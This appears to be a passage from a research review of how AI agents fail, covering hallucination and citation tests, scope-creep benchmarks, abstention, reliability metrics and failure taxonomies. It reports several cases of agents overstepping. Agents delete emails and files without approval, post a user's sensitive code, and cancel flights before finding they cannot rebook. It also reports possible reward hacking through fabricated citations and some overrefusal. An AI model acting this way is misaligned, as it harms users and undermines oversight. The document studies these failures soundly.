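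A second way to fail is to answer when the documents do not contain the answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tests this with 100 questions that come with no supporting text, and counts every answer as a hallucination, even if it is true. A separate set of 50 questions includes some that the model can answer. On that set, three older OpenAI models hallucinated 0% to 4% of the time when they were instructed to abstain and had an added mechanism that blocked unsupported answers. The instruction also made GPT-4o decline 10% of the questions it could have answered.

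*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares finished products and deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80% for answering. The products receive only the questions and aren't told about the penalty, so the test measures how willing each one is to decline by default. Jackson and colleagues invite the model to decline, so they measure something closer to its best behaviour.

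Some tests of ordinary work now penalize hallucination in their scoring, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark in which work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if a check against the source documents finds a material hallucination.

### Citations

Older studies that Naboulsi cites found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Naboulsi's own experiment tests whether the incentive to look well sourced is part of the cause of such fabrication. It uses 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. Of these, 300 are about well-known works, 300 are about real but obscure ones, and 300 have no correct citation.

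The tests used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, saved at several stages of training. Across the questions, fabrication rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% after the later stages, which train a model to give answers people prefer. Asking for citations also raised fabrication in the fully trained models but not, on average, in the others, and its effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the fully trained models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the effect of asking for citations.

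The incentive account predicts this, since a fabricated reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that later training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and it did not. A model that simply follows the instruction to supply citations would behave much the same way. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

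The rates may be somewhat too high. A language model with web search decided whether each work existed, and its searches worked badly for part of the study, which made it more likely to label a real work fake. The test also checks only whether a cited work exists, so a real judgment cited for something the court never decided would pass.

### Why the rates do not compare

GPT-5's result in 2025 can be reported as three different error rates. The model was wrong on about 49% of all questions, about 56% of those it tried to answer, and 81% of those it did not get fully right. Only the last figure is the published "hallucination rate".

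The measured hallucination rate also depends on how a test defines hallucination. If a model correctly names the capital of France without being given a document, Jackson and colleagues count the answer as correct, while *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* counts it as a hallucination. For longer answers, the rate also depends on whether a test grades individual words or whole answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators mark each hallucinated word. By that measure, a page with one invented clause is almost entirely sound, but a test that grades whole answers could fail it.

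The size of the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores about −6. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deducts 4 points instead, which lowers Opus to about −89 and Haiku only to about −71. An operator whose customers can easily check an answer might reasonably prefer the first ranking, and one whose customers can't might prefer the second.

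Finally, researchers choose the questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. GPT-5's 49% therefore is not an estimate of how often it misled ordinary users, who might have asked easier questions.

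## Controlled tests of scope creep and missing fallbacks

An agent can report its work truthfully and still have done something its user never asked for. It can also continue a task it should have dropped or passed to a person. Grading only the final answer misses both problems, so researchers put agents in simulated workplaces and check what the agents do with their tools.

### Where a task ends

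*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily finds that nothing important is gone, but the agent has made a decision she meant to make herself.

This is scope creep, and it takes several forms, which the lamp shop's assistant can illustrate:

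- *Doing more than asked.* Dana asks whether she could get a refund, and the assistant issues one.
- *Breaking an explicit instruction.* Dana says to leave her other order alone, and the assistant cancels it.
- *Using authority granted for something else.* The assistant can see Dana's address so that it can send return labels, and it uses the address to sign her up for a catalogue.

A broken instruction is the easiest of these failures to establish because the instruction states the rule. It is harder to establish that an agent did more than it was asked, since no request lists everything it permits. Someone who asks for a flight, for example, probably expects the agent to look at their calendar. Misused authority is hard for ordinary security software to catch because the system does have permission. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error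 and consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, then reports the correct fix.

Reading data can also be scope creep. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task didn't call for it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help budget a trip.

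This class overlaps with others. The agent that deleted another team's file to free up space was both cheating and exceeding its scope, and when hostile text causes an agent to exceed its scope, the failure is also a prompt injection.

### Counting unrequested actions

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions the user has not authorised. The agent can always finish without overstepping, but nothing blocks the unauthorised actions. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal to overstep.

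The tests covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setup of GLM 5.3.

Three of the models finished about 95% of their tasks, but completion rate had no correlation with overstepping across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The overstepping rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%). They overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%), which might arrive in a stored memory or a colleague's message, than under malicious injections (17.6%).

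Zhang and colleagues built every task from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each task contains some pressure to do so again. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. Agents may overstep much less often on everyday tasks. However, the test counts only the actions listed in advance, so it misses any other ways the agents overstepped.

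*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a different set of actions. It defines an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive, such as a password store. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live database. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

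They ran 500 such scenarios on four coding products, three of whose models were the same throughout:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the low rate of overstepping in OpenHands to the fact that it asks before it continues. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The absolute rates are probably somewhat overestimated, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged turned out to be fine. All of the wrongly flagged runs came from one type of scenario.

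Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, and it did no better than their other two harnesses, with averages for all three between 18.1% and 19.7%. This may be because their setup gave every agent a way to reach the user. If so, the difference between products comes from whether and how they ask the user, which an operator can change.

Users can also state the limits themselves. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request included a paragraph on what the user consented to, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs without it. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when other features of the scenarios also varied, so the larger figure applies to cases that are unusually sensitive to wording. The effect still matters for test design, because a test that spells out the limits in the request measures whether an agent can follow a list, and real users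 seldom write one.

A rougher measure for coding tasks is the size of an agent's edit compared with a reference solution. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) made this comparison across 14,922 runs and found that successful runs by Qwen models often changed more than the reference did, while larger Claude models more often matched it. This is weak evidence of scope creep, because a larger edit may be another way of solving the problem.

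### Regretting a success

None of these tests measures whether users mind the behavior. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with the agent OpenClaw and rate each task from 1 to 5. The paper uses the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts the result but regrets that the agent acted without approval.

It was strongest when the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it. All 20 students objected that it had sent the message without asking. Their ratings of how much they wanted the agent to seek approval averaged 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for every other task, and trust fell to 3.10. One student wrote that the agent should have waited for a review "even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email". The agent did what that student requested and failed only to meet an expectation the student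 hadn't stated, and may not have had until after the email was sent.

Students felt milder regret after a harmless action. Eight were surprised to find that the agent had also saved a file to their folder when it planned a two-day schedule.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more because an action is irreversible and visible to others than because its stakes are high. Students' wish for approval averaged only 2.40 when the agent checked which version of an assignment to hand in, although that task had higher stakes than the email. But the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the lost trust may reflect dislike of the email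 itself.

### Five fallbacks

The students wanted the agent to pause before an irreversible step. Pausing to ask is one of five fallbacks for when a system cannot or should not simply proceed. Any of the five can be missing when the system needs it, and all have drawbacks if used too freely.

| Fallback | Failure when it is missing | Failure when it is overused |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The system answers or acts without a sound basis | It refuses work it could do |
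| Ask | It guesses what the user could have told it | It hands the work back as a series of questions |
| Hand over | The user stays stuck with a system that cannot help | Staff receive cases the system could have settled |
| Stop | It repeats itself or wanders into other actions | It gives up just before it would have succeeded |
| Undo | A wrong or half-finished change stays in place | It reverses good work, or repeats an action while restoring an earlier state |

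An agent that fails to stop can go beyond the scope of its task. Zhang and colleagues cut off each run after 35 steps, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached that limit in 22% of its runs, mostly without finishing the task. In one of these runs, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's own workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and continued until it reached the step limit.

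A handover to a human worker can come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that workers were much less effective at restoring the quality of a chat once software had detected that the customer was frustrated. Workers who stepped in earlier on their own initiative could resolve the issue and partly repair the customer's mood. The difference may partly reflect that the chats that angered customers were harder to begin with.

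Undoing an action is the fallback with the least supporting evidence. Software can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can only compensate for a payment or a message, for example by asking for the money back, and some effects can't be compensated for at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that none of the 27 relevant works reported how often recovery succeeds.

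Restoring the agent's own state can add to the damage. Suppose the lamp shop's payment tool refunds Dana £40 but the confirmation never arrives. An assistant that treats silence as failure, or returns to a saved state from before the payment, will refund her again. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures skill at a task separately from skill at recovering after a fault, found severe duplication of this kind when confirmations went missing. Its main results come from two small open models, so they are weak evidence about stronger ones. *AgentRewind* (2026) proposes restoring the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. That would help with files on the agent's computer but could not take back money already sent to Dana.

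### When to ask

An agent that never asks will make avoidable mistakes, and one that always asks saves its user very little work. A small calculation shows where the balance lies. Let *p* be the chance that the system is about to do the wrong thing, *L* the cost of that error, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Going ahead costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c*, provided the answer settles the matter. So the system should ask when

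*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*

Dana's message, "my lamps arrived broken, refund please", is vague. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she wants to keep one of the lamps, and that a question costs her the equivalent of £1 in time and annoyance. If she can correct a mistaken return with one more message, the error might cost £5. The expected cost of going ahead is 0.1 × £5 = £0.50, which is less than £1, so the assistant should proceed. If the shop destroys returned lamps on arrival, the error costs £40 and the expected cost rises to £4, so the assistant should ask.

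Irreversibility lowers the threshold from 20% (1/5) to 2.5% (1/40). If undoing works only some of the time, the threshold falls in between. For example, if the shop stops the return nine times in ten, an error costs £8.50 on average (0.9 × £5 + 0.1 × £40), and the threshold is about 12%. An operator therefore needs to know how often undoing works, but the survey found no figure for this.

A question is also worth less if the answer may not tell the agent what it needs to know, as when the user in the weather-program test ignored most of the agent's questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by having the agent estimate how good its best action would be after each possible answer. The agent averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks the question with the largest gain if that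 gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

They compared this rule with simpler ones, such as asking questions until the model's confidence passes a fixed level. In one pair of tests, an agent had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10. An agent using a fixed confidence level treats the two tasks alike, even though the doubt acceptable in identifying an animal may be too much for diagnosing a disease. Across these and two other tasks, with several different penalties for each question the agent asked, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

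In practice every term is hard to estimate. How much an interruption disrupts the user depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies the case where several tasks compete for one person's attention. A question about one task takes time the person could have given to another, though the agent may be able to do other work while it waits. The harm from an error depends on whether the user will notice it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking now with acting and letting the user correct the result, but correction works only for mistakes the user can see and reverse.

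The model has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and models often misjudge it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate their accuracy and carry out decisions they should pass to a person, while others underestimate it and pass on decisions they could handle. The direction of the error varied with the model and the subject. Training models to reason explicitly about uncertainty and consequences brought their choices close to the best possible, including on subjects not covered in training.

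Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that consulting the user helps keep agents within bounds. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, effort and type of task, but it could still arise because clearer boundaries both prompt more questions and reduce overstepping. The simulated user was also always available and never approved an overstep, which most real users could not guarantee.

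### Unanswerable questions and impossible tasks

Some requests have no good answer, whatever the user adds. Researchers test for this by mixing questions that a model can answer with others that rest on a false premise, lack a necessary fact or concern something nobody knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 such sets of questions and tested 20 models on them. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training a model to reason at length before it answers made it worse at declining by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where that training is concentrated.

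Results from 2026 show the same weakness. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information, although they did well on complete ones. They sometimes noted the missing information while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models reasoned at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that three leading models answered nearly every unanswerable question about images under ordinary instructions, but that an extreme instruction to abstain raised one measure of correct abstention from 1% to 41%. So the models had some usable sign that a question was unanswerable,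 but did not act on it by default.

The problem is harder for an agent, because it may discover the obstacle only after it has started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that the agent should carry out and another in which a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, should make it decline or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%.

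Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, handled 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models handled fewer than half. Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at holding back. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later ones may do better.

Some agents abstained only after they had already acted. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent could safely have looked for a seat first, but it cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and then told the user it could not rebook. Its final message reads like a proper refusal, but the user has no flight. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention and detect it by checking the agent's tool calls as well as its messages.

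Ordinary training, like ordinary grading, rewards guessing, which helps explain the weakness. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and some value *c* in between for a fallback. A model that maximised this reward would attempt a task only when its chance of success exceeded *c*.

Standard training methods did not reliably get there. In a maze where the agent could head for a distant goal or a safe square nearby, one method almost stopped using the safe square when *c* was 0.1. At 0.3 or above, it soon went there every time and stopped solving mazes. An agent that always falls back produces no successes for the training to reinforce, so it stays stuck. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity,

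(1 − *c*) × log *P*(success) + *c* × log *P*(no error)

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the training keeps pushing the agent back towards attempting the task.

On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, this training reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. The model had solved at most about a fifth of the problems before the training, and it declined roughly three-quarters of them afterwards. The drop in wrong answers is a great improvement for someone who would have to check every answer, but most of the problems remain unsolved.

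### Reliability and accuracy

An operator deciding where to put a human check needs to know how a system fails as well as how often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* borrows from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields to divide reliability into four dimensions, with 12 metrics between them:

| Dimension | What it concerns | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
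| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often and how badly it breaks constraints | Compliance; severity of harm |

The metrics are meant to be separate from accuracy. Consistency of outcomes, for example, is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds at a task in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on it, and one that fails all five scores a perfect 1. The high score for constant failure makes sense because an operator can assign a person to a task that always fails but cannot plan around one that fails at random.

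The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks that require browsing the web and using files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It ran each task five times, then again with reworded requests, altered data formats and deliberate tool faults. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on the assistant tasks.

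The results behind the average were mixed. Newer models broke fewer constraints, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. Most models coped well with failing tools but could still go wrong when someone merely reworded the request. Outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, did not noticeably improve on the assistant tasks. This metric matters most for fallbacks. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to decide which tasks to hand over.

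An agent that always succeeded would also be consistent, so reliability and accuracy cannot diverge indefinitely. The overall score also depends on the researchers' choices. They weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and exclude safety because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. For systems that act on the world or keep memories, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, so its definition of reliability includes the ability to undo what a system has done.

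### Failures that raise no alarm

A fallback needs a trigger. Many products reach their models through a gateway, software that passes requests to several model providers and switches between them when one is down. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) divide gateway failures into loud ones, which produce an error that ordinary monitoring can detect, and silent ones. In a silent failure, the request returns HTTP code 200, the standard signal for success, but its content is corrupted.

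They found one while testing their own gateway. It kept conversation histories in a shared store, and when many conversations ran at once, one could overwrite part of another. Almost every conversation stayed intact with five simultaneous sessions, but only about 28% did with 100, and the backup model was receiving fragments of other people's chats. Every request still reported success, so the researchers noticed the problem only because they were also measuring whether the replies stayed coherent.

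In a second case, from a public bug report, a gateway gave the same number to separate tool calls that a model had made together. The receiving program joined them into one garbled command and saved it in the conversation. An error appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network problem.

The model did nothing wrong in either case, and it had no reason to decline or ask. If the lamp shop's assistant received another customer's message during Dana's chat, it could refund the wrong order while following its instructions correctly. Checking the content, such as whether the order number belongs to the person in the chat, could catch this error, but checking the connection could not.

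A failure that raises an error does trigger a fallback, though possibly a bad one. When a provider had a brief fault in Pandey and Singh's tests, 100 agents all retried after the same fixed delay, and their requests kept colliding until a quarter had failed permanently. Adding a random amount of time to each delay spreads out the retries.

Pandey and Singh, who work for a company in this field, argue that the most severe gateway failures are silent. Two of the five entries in their catalogue are silent failures, which shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. Bug reports would undercount them because people report what they notice.

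### Agents in teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a task among several agents can remove checks. Either one agent or a team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager split the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

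The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 a patient. Failure here means departing from the balance between cost and detection that a single agent chose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than about 5 for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task is a poor guide to its gap on another.

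Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may each fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to find that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they found it. Some explained the problem away or left it to another agent.

Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. When the researchers adjusted statistically for whether any agent had tested for the harm, discovered it and tried to fix it, the difference shrank by 84%, to 4 points. This is strong evidence that these behaviours matter, but it doesn't prove that they caused the difference, partly because the language model that labelled them knew how each run had ended. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap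 for only one model.

Many of the failures were the opposite of scope creep. Each programmer kept to its assigned part, as a well-behaved agent should, but none was responsible for the safety of the whole program. Operators could make this worse by training or instructing agents to stay strictly within their tasks.

Group chats did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem they saw did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of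 single agents on the sepsis task, and did the same on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

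## What execution traces show

Researchers who study execution traces read failed runs to find out what went wrong. This is slow, because a trace can have dozens of steps, but it can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. Controlled tests usually start with a failure the researchers already have in mind, such as an agent that deletes too much.

### From traces to categories

Most of these studies use grounded theory, a method from sociology in which the categories come from the material instead of from a theory chosen beforehand. It usually goes like this:

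1. Several people read traces without a list of categories. Wherever something goes wrong, they write a short description, called an open code.
2. They compare their codes, merge those that describe the same thing, and group the results into broader categories.
3. They keep reading until new traces stop producing new categories, a point called saturation.
4. They freeze the definitions and use them to label the remaining traces.
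5. Several people label some of the same traces independently and measure how often they agree.

The finer the categories of failure, the more runs a study has to examine before it stops finding new ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad and narrower categories, but on average only 21 of the 26 labels. Samples of 200 contained about 24 labels, and samples of 2,000 contained nearly all of them. A small study can therefore find the main kinds of failure but miss rare ones, which may include the most harmful.

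This resembles the test that Arbuzov and colleagues proposed for their logarithmic limit on the number of named modes. Under a logarithmic curve, every fourfold increase in runs adds the same number of labels. Here, going from 50 to 200 runs added about three labels, and going from 500 to 2,000 added about one, so growth was slower than logarithmic. But the researchers drew their samples from the same runs that had produced the list, so the count could not pass 26 and had to flatten.

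### MAST and teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which many later studies reuse. It covers systems in which several agents with different roles share a task. Expert annotators built the categories from about 150 traces. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which has grown to 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

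| Group | Stage | Failure modes, with their share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Design choices before the run, though the effects often appear during it | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task description (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | During the run | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent (1.9%); withholding information (0.9%) |
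| Verification (23.5%) | Mostly at the end | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The stages are approximate. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which uses MAST to study teams that reorganise themselves, notes that some failure modes span several stages and affect later exchanges between agents.

Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 while developing the scheme and 0.79 when applying it to new frameworks and tasks. The language model's agreement with human annotators was 0.77. Small differences between the modes' shares in the table mean little, because the shares depend mostly on the model's labels, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different model judges can disagree about detailed causes even when given the same inputs and definitions.

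A single run can have several labels. In one run, the agent responsible for a phone app had found in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it did not tell the agent supervising it. The supervisor kept trying to log in with the wrong kind of username, never asked for the right one, and eventually gave up on the task. This run involves both withholding information and failing to ask for it, and either agent could have prevented the failure.

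Percentages from different studies are also easy to misread because one conversation can have several labels. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST to three small open models and found system-design failures in 88.2% of conversations. MAST's 44.2% is a share of labels, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The group names imply causes that the traces do not establish. A trace can show that an agent repeated a step, but calling this a system-design failure is a judgement about its cause. A developer who had given the agent clear instructions to stop might blame the model instead. Wang and colleagues found that "incorrect verification" covered five kinds of origin, which is a reason to treat these labels as descriptions of behaviour rather than diagnoses.

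### AgentRx and the critical step

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the one failure in each run that made success impossible. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 170 failed runs from four sources:

- 39 came from the retail tasks in τ-bench, which use a single agent.
- 42 came from Flash, a team of agents that diagnoses recurring faults in live cloud services.
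- 44 came from Magentic-One, a team that browses the web and works with files.
- 45 came from earlier collections, mainly MAST's, and covered software development, maths and other work.

Annotators first marked every failure in a run. They then chose the critical step, which is the earliest failure from which the run did not recover, and gave it exactly one category.

In one Magentic-One run, a browsing agent failed to download a research paper. The coordinating agent passed the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the paper but then tried to open it under a file name that did not exist. The team never recovered from this error, so the critical step is the invented file name rather than the failed downloads. An earlier dataset had blamed the browsing agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several explanations can be plausible for the same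 failure.

Totals that count only critical steps leave out most of the failures. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, almost seven each. In one run with 22 failures, the browsing agent failed ten times to find arrival times for a particular date, and the coordinator made 12 unsuitable attempts to get them by contacting someone, mostly by email. This run appears in the totals as one failure to follow instructions.

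Labelling took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes a run. To measure agreement, three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their average kappa was 0.89. All 30 came from the first three sources, which had shaped the categories. The annotators labelled the fourth source only after freezing the definitions, so it is a fairer test of whether the categories transfer. However, Barke and colleagues report no agreement figure for it.

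The table lists the nine failure categories and the percentage of runs in which each was the critical failure. It also gives the approximate point between request and effects where each category mainly arises.

| Category | Point of divergence | Retail | Cloud | Web and files | Earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or plan not followed | Action through tools; sometimes checking | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
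| Invented information | Interpretation and plan; answer | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Invalid tool call | Action through tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Tool output misread | Interpretation and plan | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| User's goal or limits misunderstood | Interpretation and plan | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Under-specified intent | The request | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No tool for the request | Action through tools; checking and stopping | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
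| Blocked by a safety rule or website | Action through tools; checking and stopping | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| Connection or system fault | Action through tools; material read in | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The operator's standing instructions have no category because the annotators treated the operator's policy as part of the standard. If the invented lamp shop's instructions wrongly gave customers 30 days from purchase, an assistant that refused Dana for that reason would be following its instructions correctly. Hostile text has no category either. An agent that obeyed an instruction planted in a web page would probably fall under "instructions or plan not followed", along with agents that skipped a step.

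Three of the categories describe obstacles, which an agent can handle well or badly. In one of the paper's examples, a website blocks an agent that is looking up prices. The agent tries other sources, then tells the user what stopped it and how to get the prices directly. This is close to an ideal fallback, but the run still counts as a failure. In another run, the coordinator asked a browsing agent six times to take a snapshot from a video, although the agent had no means of doing so. The run is categorized as "no tool for the request", though the five repeated requests might bother a user more than the missing tool.

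### How the setting changes the mix

Under-specified intent was the critical failure in 13 of the 39 retail runs and in none of the 44 web runs. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the design of the tests may explain much of it. The simulated customers in the retail runs follow scripts. One script called for a black lamp without specifying which, and the shop sold several, so the agent could not reliably choose the one the test expected. The annotators attributed the failure to the user, not the agent. Most of the web tasks pose a complete question with a fixed answer, so a user has less to leave out.

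Some of the 33.3% comes from badly written scripts, a problem other researchers have also found in τ-bench, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real shoppers are vague. It also includes cases where the agent was at fault because it should have asked for a missing detail and did not.

Misread tool output was more consistent, accounting for about a third of critical failures in three of the four settings and a fifth in retail. With so few runs, the lower retail figure could easily be chance. The pattern also held in the earlier collections, which did not influence the categories. Agents in these runs often had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so giving them more sources would not have helped.

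Invalid tool calls were critical in only one of the 170 runs. This may be because a malformed call usually produces an error message, which gives the agent a chance to correct the call, while a misread result produces no warning.

### Checking a claim against the trace

AgentRx also includes a program that looks for the critical step automatically. The program checks each step against constraints, which are rules that a correct run should satisfy. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies at that step, and an assertion, which tests whether the step satisfies it. If the rule applies, the program records whether the step passed and the evidence for that result.

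A language model writes some constraints before the analysis starts, using the tool descriptions and any operator policy. It writes others for each step, using the request and everything that has happened so far.

In one retail run, the agent looked up a T-shirt and told the customer that 11 options were available. The program checked this claim as follows:

1. The guard applied because the agent's message mentioned T-shirts.
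2. The program found the latest result from the product lookup tool, which listed each version of the shirt and whether it was available.
3. It counted the versions marked as available.
4. It took the number from the agent's message and compared the two.

The numbers differed, so the program recorded a violation at that step. After checking the whole run, the program gives the list of violations to a language model, which chooses the critical step and its category. The best versions matched the annotators' choice of step in 36% to 83% of runs, depending on the setting.

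Ordinary code can check constraints that only compare two numbers, but others require a language model, such as the rule that the agent must describe a cancellation and get the customer's clear agreement before cancelling an order. The program counts a violation only when the evidence is definite, so unclear cases pass.

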